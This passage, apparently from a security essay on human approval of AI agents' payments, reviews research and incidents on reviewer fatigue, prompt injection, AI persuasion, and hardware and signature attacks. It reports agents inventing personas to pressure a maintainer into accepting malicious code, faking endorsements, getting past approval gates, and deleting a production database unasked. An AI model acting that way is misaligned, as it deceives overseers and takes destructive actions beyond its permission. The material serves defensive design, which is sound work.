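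The monitoring program was more effective when it could block actions by itself. In a separate test with two AI agents, it cut the number of attack runs that did harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when part of the record was missing and the program blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the actions it can't assess to a person, with a note of what is missing.

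A consequence statement for the €8,000 invoice might read, "This account number comes from a letter that arrived last week. Nobody has confirmed it with the supplier." The manager could find both facts in a log, but she would have to know to look for them.

### What careful review costs

At 33.2 seconds each, 200 requests take about 1 hour 51 minutes to review. A firm could spend that time if it brought reliable protection, but volunteers working at that pace still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

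The volunteers also refused about 14% of the harmless requests. Suppose two of a manager's 200 requests are harmful. At the rates in the study, she would on average stop 1.5 of the harmful requests and refuse 28 harmless ones. After a few weeks of complaints from suppliers, she would probably start approving more readily. The volunteers had less reason to relax, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare, as they are in most firms.

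Adding a reviewer helps less than it may seem to. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a given request is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

It would take about fifteen such reviewers to match the 89% that Anthropic's classifier caught. Two people who each miss 24.2%, as the volunteers with the best screen did, would together catch about 94%. So a firm that can afford a second reviewer should first make sure the one it has can see the relevant facts. Both estimates are optimistic if the reviewers read the same screen.

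### Believing the agent

In Hossain's study, people knew their task was to judge requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people who were busy with another task. They built nine working environments in which an attacker had already compromised the AI agent, and 303 participants each worked through three of them. One agent ranked job applicants and obeyed a note hidden in a CV. Another compared travel options and inflated a competitor's price. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

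With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, counting everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure". The paper also gives a stricter figure of 2.7%, which counts only those who could also describe the attack correctly. One passage in the paper calls the 2.7% a rate of perception, which blurs the difference. The higher figure is more relevant to a signer, because she can refuse a payment that looks wrong without working out how the fraud operates.

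A warning that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious raised the two rates to 25.0% and 17.2%. The comparison is less reliable because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people each, while its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Such a warning can also appear only if a program has already recognised the output as suspicious.

Warnings seem to work best when people can check the problem quickly. An interrupting warning raised the share who noticed a false search result from 9.8% to 50%, but the share who noticed a manipulated travel comparison only from 7.9% to 15%. A changed bank account is more like the travel comparison, since the signer can't check it from what's on the screen. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. Technical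 experts did no better than other participants.

These participants were online workers using invented documents, and nobody had asked them to guard anything. A finance manager who knows that fraudsters target changed accounts should do better than 8.6%. But if she also uses the agent as her assistant all day, the experiment fairly represents her situation, because she will have relied on the agent for hours by the time it asks for a signature.

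### Changing an opinion and obtaining a signature

The AI-box games did not establish how persuasive an AI can be, but several large experiments have now measured it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the most demanding comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They paid elite debaters, including four world champions, to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The debaters prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

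The AI models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Accuracy mattered little, as people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel lied to.

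A signature, though, has consequences that an opinion on a survey does not. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring signatures by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information, for example, worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Experiments that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to how easily an agent could obtain an approval.

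Signing a petition is still much easier than approving a suspicious payment, because it takes a minute, costs no money and breaks no rule. In a follow-up to the experiment with the debaters, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. An AI model raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither experiment tested whether an AI can get a trained employee to spend her employer's money against her own suspicions. She may also be able to find out with one phone call whether the supplier changed banks, an option that someone arguing about nuclear disarmament lacks.

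In other respects, the agent's task may be easier than the experiments suggest. Most of the change in opinion faded within five to ten months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people surveyed again. That fading matters in an election campaign, but an approval needs to last only until the bank executes the payment. The petition experiments also had their largest effect on people who already supported the cause. A finance manager usually wants to pay her suppliers, so the agent only has to get her to act on that wish.

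The strongest evidence that AI persuasion is weak in everyday life may not apply to signers either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation devoted to the subject moved another group's by 0.36. Much of the difference came from lack of opportunity, since the policy never came up for 40% of the people with the stealthy chatbot.

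An approval gate gives the agent that opportunity with every request. The manager has to consider the payment, and an agent that can write to her can keep discussing it for as long as she keeps reading. The result is reassuring about casual remarks from an assistant, but it is a reason for caution about letting the agent argue its case.

### Agents that press people to approve

Agents have already put pressure on people with the authority to refuse them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer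 refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident shows that an agent can turn to deceiving an approver without anyone telling it to, but the nine runs aren't an estimate of how often an invoice agent would take unsanctioned actions.

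Asking the agent whether its request is harmful may not help. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often went ahead with the attack even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test.

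The agent's fake supporters are a particular problem for firms that require several signatures. The news site The Record reports that after a GitHub user exposed the malware, the agent arranged more endorsements and timed them to look like independent feedback. An invoice agent with access to email could similarly write to the finance manager in the purchasing manager's name: "I've spoken to the supplier and it's fine." The finance manager would then sign partly because of a check that nobody made. The bank would still require the purchasing manager's own signature, but the agent could send her the same kind of message in the finance manager's name. The signers can avoid this by ignoring any approval without a valid signature and making their own decisions before they see anyone else's.

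An agent can also make refusal unpleasant. Earlier in 2026, one publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Such an attack may not reverse the decision, but it makes the next refusal harder, including for other maintainers who hear about it. In a firm, a milder version could be a stream of messages to the owner, perhaps all accurate, about bills that the finance manager is holding up. The owner can protect the manager by agreeing in advance that a late payment is acceptable if she was checking a changed account, and by limiting whom the agent can write to.

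### Fewer requests and more time

Sending a person fewer requests, the obvious remedy for fatigue, doesn't by itself make her stricter. In Yan's experiment, users whose AI reviewer cleared some of the actions approved 46.1% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything. The difference may be chance, and the simulated day was too short to exhaust anyone. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people automatically spend the time they save on the remaining requests.

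A mandatory delay gives the manager time to investigate and makes it harder for the agent to exploit a deadline. If every first payment to a changed account waits until the next working day, the agent gains nothing by submitting the invoice at five o'clock. The rule has to apply even to urgent cases, or the agent can get around it by claiming urgency. The persuasion experiments don't show whether an argument is less convincing after a night's sleep, since their follow-ups came months later, so the case for a delay depends on the manager using the time to investigate.

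Firms could also test whether their signers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a fraudulent request, recording whether the manager catches it, and telling her afterwards. This would make suspicious requests less rare and give the firm an estimate of how many real ones she misses. Li and colleagues recommend practice with simulated attacks. In their study, over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack after receiving reminders or interrupting warnings said they would be more careful in future, though it is unknown whether they were.

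### Keeping the agent away from the signer

Another approach is to let the agent talk but warn the signer when it manipulates her. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such warnings with 488 people who sought advice from an AI model with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering savers towards risky investments. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the aim on a 100-point scale without warnings, and 3.3 points when labels named the model's tactics and motives during the conversation. The labels affected how ethical or reliable people thought the model was more than whether they intended to follow its advice.

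The labels came from a plan that the researchers had instructed the model to write before each reply, which a real attacker wouldn't supply. When they tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, their AI classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance would predict, and the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. For now, a firm can't rely on a program to alert the manager when the agent is manipulating her.

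Limiting what the agent can write is more practical. But the AI models restricted to short messages and a human pace were still about as persuasive as the best debaters, and a firm shouldn't want a program that requests money to be that persuasive. It would be safer if the manager and the agent had no conversation at all. The manager would take any questions about a request to a colleague or the supplier.

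An honest agent may know something useful, such as that the supplier announced its change of bank months ago. It could attach the announcement, and the manager could read it after checking where it came from. Cutting off the chat achieves little if the agent can still reach her through other people's mailboxes, so the firm has to restrict its email access as well.

### Calling the supplier

When a supplier's account details change, the most useful check is still to call the supplier on the number in an old contract. The call can reveal a forged letter that the manager would miss however carefully she read the request. It also gives her a reason to refuse even if she can't win an argument with the agent. She has to place the call herself, because a thief can phone her and claim to be the supplier. She should also ask the supplier to read out the new account number, rather than reading it out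 herself and asking them to confirm it.

If a call takes ten minutes, checking two changed accounts takes twenty minutes of her afternoon. Calling about all 200 payments in the earlier example would take more than 33 hours, so the method works only if fixed rules have already picked out the few that need a call. It can still fail if the thief has diverted the supplier's phone or has an accomplice in the supplier's accounts department. For very large sums, the firm could also call a second person at the supplier on a separate number.

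A tired manager may also log a call she never made. To prevent this, the firm's software could send a short code to the supplier's old number and release the payment only after she enters it. She would then have to speak to whoever answers that number to get the code, but the software couldn't detect whether she had asked about the account.

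## Does every consequential action need the signature?

Requiring a signature prevents an action only if the system that carries out the action enforces the requirement. Suppose the finance manager refuses to sign for the €8,000 until she has spoken to the supplier. Her refusal keeps the money in the account only if the bank won't pay without her signature. If the bank also accepts orders from the agent's own login, the agent can make the payment without her.

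Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object. It is easiest to apply on a single computer whose operating system handles every request. An agent that pays bills works across a bank, a mailbox, an accounting system and perhaps a dozen websites, and no single program stands between it and all of them. So for each kind of harm, someone at the firm has to work out which party would carry out the action and whether it checks for a signature.

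### Where the refusal happens

Many products put the approval gate in the agent's software. The program displays the payment and sends the order only if the manager clicks "approve". The bank gets no record of the click. It pays because the order arrives with a valid token, which is stored on the same computer as the agent.

A gateway on a separate machine, like Kodathala's, is safer because it keeps the token away from the agent. It still fails if another credential for the account exists. To guard against this, the firm can have the bank record the manager's public key and reject any payment to a new account unless she has signed it. This is enforcement at the resource, meaning whoever holds the money checks the signature.

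| What the agent does | Gate in the agent's software | Gateway holding the bank token | Bank requires the manager's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the payment tool as intended | Waits for her | Waits for her | Waits for her |
| Sends an order from another program on its computer | Bank pays | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
| Finds an old bank login on a shared drive | Bank pays | Bank pays | Bank refuses |
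| Changes the supplier's record before she reviews the payment | She may sign | She may sign | She may sign |

No check at the bank can close the gap in the bottom row, because the manager's signature is genuine. The supplier's record also needs protection in the accounting system that stores it.

How much harm a partial gate prevents depends on the agent. Suppose ten routes lead to the firm's money and nine require a signature. If an agent makes mistakes at random and uses all the routes equally, the gate will catch about nine mistakes in ten. An agent looking for a way to pay a thief needs only the tenth route. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents on most of the ten models they tested got past at least one approval gate within their reach. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's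 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). So a firm can't assume that an agent will use only the routes it was meant to.

### Credentials that open too much

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. By the account of Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token on the user's computer, decided that deletion would help with an unrelated problem, and sent the request, though nobody had told it to delete anything (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

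The token was long-lived and worked for everything in the customer's account. PocketOS's founder, whom The Daily WTF quotes, had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company hadn't made the difference obvious.

Railway also protected the same action differently depending on how a request arrived. Customers who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. The delay is applied at the resource, so it works whether the request comes from a person, a script or an agent, and whichever token they use. But it helps only if someone notices within two days, and it wouldn't help if an agent with the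 database password emptied the tables instead of deleting the whole database.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a forgotten token. If a token expires after 15 minutes, an agent that finds it at a random time in the following year has about a 0.003% chance that it still works. The firm then has to protect whatever issues new tokens, since an agent that can request one at any time has lasting access in practice. Tokens should also be narrow, like the capability tokens that allow one payment to one account.

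Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and it can bypass the new connection if an old token is still on the computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an imaginary case close to the invoice example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's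 trusted identity. The agencies recommend checking permissions each time the agent acts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that can make large payments on its own.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

An agent can also skip a second approval because the person it works for doesn't need one. This seems to have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025, though Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

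The Financial Times cited four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it.

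In its public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

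The company called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon confirms that the permissions were too broad and doesn't dispute in its reply that the change went ahead without a second approval. It lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, which suggests that the access involved hadn't always required it. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent inherited permissions that bypassed a second approval, although it comes partly from unnamed employees. Neither side has published logs showing whether the engineer approved Kiro's plan or had turned its prompts off.

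Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. This is also a reason not to give an agent its operator's permissions, since a company may tolerate a gap in its rules that it trusts a few experienced engineers not to use. If the production system itself requires two people's approval, the rule applies to both the engineer and the agent.

The same problem arises at the firm if the agent works under the finance manager's login. If the bank lets her release payments below €10,000 on her own, the agent can release the €8,000 payment. The agent needs a separate login that can prepare payments but not release them.

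### Recovery routes and changes to the rules

Every approval system needs recovery routes for lost phones, forgotten passwords and broken software. These routes often have weaker checks, because the people who need them have lost the usual means of proving who they are. Suppose the bank requires the manager's fingerprint for a payment but enrols a new phone for anyone who can open her email. Anyone with access to her email can then make a payment, however good the fingerprint check is.

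Agent software has fallback routes too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six widely used coding agents. Three ran commands in a sandbox only if the user turned it on, and one had no sandbox. The other two used a sandbox by default but, when a command failed inside it, offered to run the command again outside. The user sees a similar offer whether the sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or stopped something harmful.

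A recovery route should be at least as hard to use as the route it replaces. Before enrolling a new phone, the bank could require a second manager's signature, notify every signer and wait a day. The firm must still be able to pay wages if the manager loses her phone. It could enrol a spare device in advance and lock it in a safe, or keep an emergency procedure that pays only accounts the firm has used before.

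Changes to the rules need the same protection. The six agencies would forbid agents to modify their own privileges and would keep them from writing to the logs of their actions. The firm should protect the payment limits, supplier records and list of signers, as well as the list of actions that need a signature. That last list is easy to forget because it looks like configuration rather than authority over money.

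### Actions classed as harmless

A gate usually covers a list of dangerous actions that somebody has to write. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the evidence of an attack as part of what looks like routine maintenance.

An agent that only reads can still leak a password, and a leak can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. Yet people class reading as harmless more often than any other action. In the study of coding agents, 17% of the 207 reports of actual harm or working attacks involved leaked secrets. Similarly, an invoice agent allowed to read everything could disclose the firm's customer list or the prices the firm pays, even without making a payment.

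Lists also fail when they name tools or commands instead of effects. In 77 of the study's 290 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover the same operation on the command line. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. The researchers would put the check in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files, because every program has to go through it to open a file. A rule about one file then applies no matter which command is used to open it.

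Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* addresses the problem of an incomplete list. The slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise it as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". Suppose the agent has 200 functions and the firm's staff overlook ten of them when they write the rules. The agent can use all ten if the rules list what it may not do, but none of them if the rules list what it may do.

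Mistaken refusals are also easier to catch than mistaken approvals, because someone complains and the staff correct the rule, whereas nobody may notice a mistaken approval until the harm is done. But refusing by default interrupts more legitimate work, and people who tire of the interruptions turn the protection off.

### When people remove the gate themselves

The April 2026 study of coding agents is the largest collection of evidence on this problem. It covers 290 public reports about 13 products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had already happened in 158 of the reports, somebody had demonstrated an attack in 49, and the other 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers think users in the 80 reports involving automatic approval accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

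Other users removed a particular protection for a sensible reason and left it off. One switched off delete protection so an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox also led some people to disable the sandbox completely. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent.

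These numbers aren't enough to determine how much more dangerous automatic approval is. It was a factor in about 28% of the reports, but Claude Code's users started a quarter of their sessions with permission prompts off, so a similar share would appear even if the setting made no difference. The products and dates don't match well enough for comparison. People are also more likely to post about disasters than about sessions where nothing went wrong.

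The researchers propose asking the user less often and making more actions reversible. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. It interrupts the user for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to respond less often.

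A YoloFS user who accepts a hundred changes at once may not read them, but they still get to inspect the results and make one decision at the end. Someone who has switched off all prompts doesn't get to decide at all. The method works only for effects that stay inside the computer, so it can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out. The firm gets a similar benefit if the agent can draft payments freely but not release them, because the manager has little reason to switch off a gate that doesn't slow the agent's other work.

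### Harm that nobody has to authorize

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents until someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

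If Amazon's account is right, a gate on the tool's actions would not have prevented the incident, because the tool only answered a question and an engineer with the necessary permissions acted on the answer. A second engineer might have caught the mistake, unless they had consulted the same tool. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The remedy for that is again to set limits at the resource on how much any one person's change can break. According to Roytburg, a senior executive told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, although Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

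The firm's agent could do similar harm without requesting a payment. It could misread a contract and wrongly tell the owner that the firm has until June to cancel. It could overstate next month's income, leading her to take on a loan the firm can't repay. It could also never submit a supplier's invoice for payment, so that the supplier stops deliveries. Gates can't catch omissions because they only react to requests.

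Other measures help with some of these cases. The agencies recommend that agents show where the main parts of an answer come from, and a link to a wiki page last edited three years ago might have made the Amazon engineer hesitate. A simple program that doesn't involve the agent could compare the firm's incoming invoices with its payments and report any overdue invoices. For a loan or a cancelled contract, the owner should look at the original documents before she signs, because her signature is then the last check.

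### How much of the harm passes through a gate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many actions would need a signature. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

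At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need about eight signatures. If each took 33 seconds, as with the best screen in Hossain's study, the signer would spend less than five minutes a day signing. So people can approve only the irreversible actions, rather than everything or nothing, at least where someone can identify them beforehand.

But 0.8% of actions could account for most of the harm or for very little of it. Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, so its figures don't capture harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. It also couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or simulated. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the harm agents could do comes from actions that a signer could block.

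The share matters as much as the quality of the signer. If a share *s* of the possible harm passes through the gate and the signer blocks a share *b* of that, the gate prevents

*s* × *b*

of the total. Suppose *s* is 60% and *b* is 90%, so that the gate prevents 54% of the harm. Improving the signer until she blocks 99% raises this only to about 59%. Extending the gate to cover 80% of the harm, with the original signer, raises it to 72%. These figures are invented, but a firm that has already bought good signing devices may gain more from looking for unguarded routes than from buying better ones. Against an agent that searches for such routes, *s* also falls over time, because the agent moves to whatever the gate doesn't cover.

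Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. Its data give this some support. New users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns. Experienced users, who auto-approved more actions, interrupted it in about 9%. Stepping in works when a long programming task goes wrong gradually, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with a single request.

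For an agent that only pays bills, *s* is probably high, because the worst it can do is send money to the wrong place, and the bank can refuse the payment. The firm still has to list every way money can leave. Besides bank transfers, there may be a company card whose number the agent can type into a website, a direct debit that lets a supplier collect payments without a new signature each time, and refunds to customers through the online shop. The firm's staff can then try each route with a small sum and no signature. If the money moves, the manager's signature doesn't protect that route.

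## Can the hardware and the signatures be broken?

Suppose the firm's bank pays out only on orders signed with the finance manager's key. A thief could still get the €8,000 without deceiving her, by copying the key from her device, making the device sign an order she never approved, or finding a mathematical shortcut that produces valid signatures without the device. Tamper-resistant hardware protects mainly against copying.

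### Valid commands in the wrong order

A hardware security module takes commands from a computer, so an attacker who controls that computer can command the module. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that valid commands sent in an order the designer hadn't expected could break a module's security rules.

Their simplest example concerns the Visa Security Module, a device from the 1980s that protected customers' PINs in networks of cash machines. To create a key for a new cash machine, the module generated two random shares, *K₁* and *K₂*, and printed them for two people to carry there separately. It combined them as *K₁* ⊕ *K₂*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 wherever they match. The bank's programmers received only encrypted copies of the shares. But a programmer could submit the same share twice, and

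*K₁* ⊕ *K₁* = 0.

The module then accepted an all-zero key. Another command, meant for cash machines that had lost their connection, encrypted the bank's PIN key under a cash machine's key. The programmer could run this command with the all-zero key in place of the cash machine's key, decrypt the result and compute any customer's PIN.

A second attack revealed PINs without removing the PIN key from the module. The programmer entered a customer's account number as if it were a key for protecting messages, then had the module encrypt it under the PIN key. The bank calculated PINs the same way, so the output was the customer's PIN. Bond and Anderson found this attack by writing a program that worked out which kinds of data the commands could turn into which others.

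Physical tamper resistance didn't prevent such attacks. IBM's 4758 was, according to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the first commercial product to reach the US government's highest rating for tamper resistance, yet its standard banking software had about 150 commands and several flaws of this type. One flaw affected keys split among three or more people. The software used one command for the first share and another for all the rest, so the first holder and any one of the others could load a key of their choice, even if the bank believed that this took three people. Finextra's *students crack bank security systems* notes that a US agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software.

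Bond and Anderson thought the older Visa module managed its most important keys better, partly because officials handled them at a terminal attached to the device. The 4758 was a component inside a PC, so its safety could also depend on the PC's operating system and network. A firm that uses a module to approve an agent's payments should change the module's settings only at a keypad the agent can't reach.

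### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's signing keys to issue at least 531 false certificates. One of them was for Google's websites, and somebody used it to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September.

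Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation the Dutch government commissioned, describes a well-guarded signing system. The security module stood in a room with a hand scanner and a PIN lock, behind two sets of controlled doors. Two people had to approve each ordinary certificate. A staff member then sent the request to a server, where software had the module sign it automatically.

On 17 June, the intruder broke into a web server running outdated software. The intruder reached the certificate servers through the company's network on 1 July, without having to enter the room, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. A different program handled the two-person approval, so an intruder who controlled the certificate servers could skip it.

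This worked only with keys that were active in the module. Staff activated a key by inserting a smartcard and entering a PIN, after which the software could sign without them. Fox-IT couldn't establish whether someone had left the cards in the module, because DigiNotar had almost no records of when the cards were used and the module had lost its logs when it was switched off. The evidence that many keys were active is that the servers kept publishing signed lists of cancelled certificates automatically. Fox-IT left open exactly how staff activated the keys and whether the system could start up unattended.

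One card, which held the key for signing certificates used in shop payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. The intruder had also taken over the server for those certificates, but Fox-IT could rule out only that signing authority as a source of false certificates. Locking the card away seems to have protected its key better than the guarded room protected the others. A phone that requires a fingerprint for every signature applies the same precaution automatically.

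DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that checked issued certificates against the office's own records. The firm could run a similar test by checking every payment the bank has made against the approvals its managers remember giving. DigiNotar's intruder also deleted records on the servers, so the test has to run on a computer the agent doesn't control.

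### What each device has to trust

With any signing device, the manager still has to trust the company that made it, its firmware (the software built into it), and often an operating system or a locked door.

| Device | Maker and firmware | Operating system | Physical custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Must keep the key inside and offer no dangerous sequence of commands | The attached computer can't read the key but may be able to request signatures | The casing resists tampering, and a guarded room adds protection |
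| Hardware wallet | Must protect the key and show the order correctly | The laptop's system doesn't matter if the owner reads the wallet's screen | The owner has to keep the wallet and its PIN safe |
| Phone with a secure chip | Must protect the key and check the fingerprint correctly | The phone's own system must show the right order | The owner has to keep the phone |
| Processor enclave | Must isolate the program and protect the key behind its attestations | The design assumes that the system may be hostile | Whoever runs the machine must keep strangers away from its memory |

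In autumn 2025, researchers showed why the last entry matters with three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require someone to open the computer and attach equipment to its memory, at a cost of about $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM broke the guarantee that nobody outside an Intel enclave can read or alter its data. WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted keys that sign attestations, and TEE.fail did so on recent servers with the newest type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access.

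A stolen attestation key can do harm far from the machine it came from. A thief could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home, and use it to convince the bank that a program he wrote is running in a genuine enclave. Locking up the firm's own server wouldn't stop him. So the bank should check both that the attestation comes from a genuine machine and that this machine is the one the firm enrolled.

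An agent needs a robot or a person to open a server for it, though the person needn't know what they are helping with. An agent that buys things for the firm could order a device disguised as a replacement memory module from an accomplice's shop and book a technician to install it. This is speculative, and the technician would be one more person who might ask questions. The firm can make this attack harder by requiring a manager's signature for any work on the machines that hold its keys. If a person is steering the agent through prompt injection, that person may already have someone inside the data centre.

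Interface attacks don't require physical access. An agent that can send commands to a module can read its manual and try thousands of command sequences overnight. It has much less to experiment with if it can only submit requests to a separate gateway.

### Faster discovery, slow replacement

AI models have become good at finding flaws that human experts missed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system. This matters most for phones, where the operating system displays the order that the manager reads. It is weaker evidence of flaws in a wallet's secure chip, which runs far less code and gives outsiders fewer ways to interact with it.

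The same model also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that it worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, after human experts had spent two years reviewing the scheme. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of

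2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million.

HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. The search cost about $100,000 in computing time. That would be too much to spend for a single €8,000 payment, but worthwhile if the same weakness gave access to thousands of accounts.

Replacing equipment takes much longer than 60 hours. When Bond and Anderson wrote in 2001, perhaps 20,000 banks operated more than 600,000 cash machines, and some technology from the late 1970s was still in use. Some modern devices, such as the YubiKey, don't accept firmware updates, so the owner has to buy a new one to fix a flaw. This prevents an attacker from installing a malicious update, but it is inconvenient if the firm has to replace every key in a week.

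According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, a US executive order this year brought the federal deadline for replacing cryptography forward from 2035 to 2030. The National Security Agency (NSA) has also told operators of national security systems to identify equipment they can't update.

### The cryptographic results of 2026

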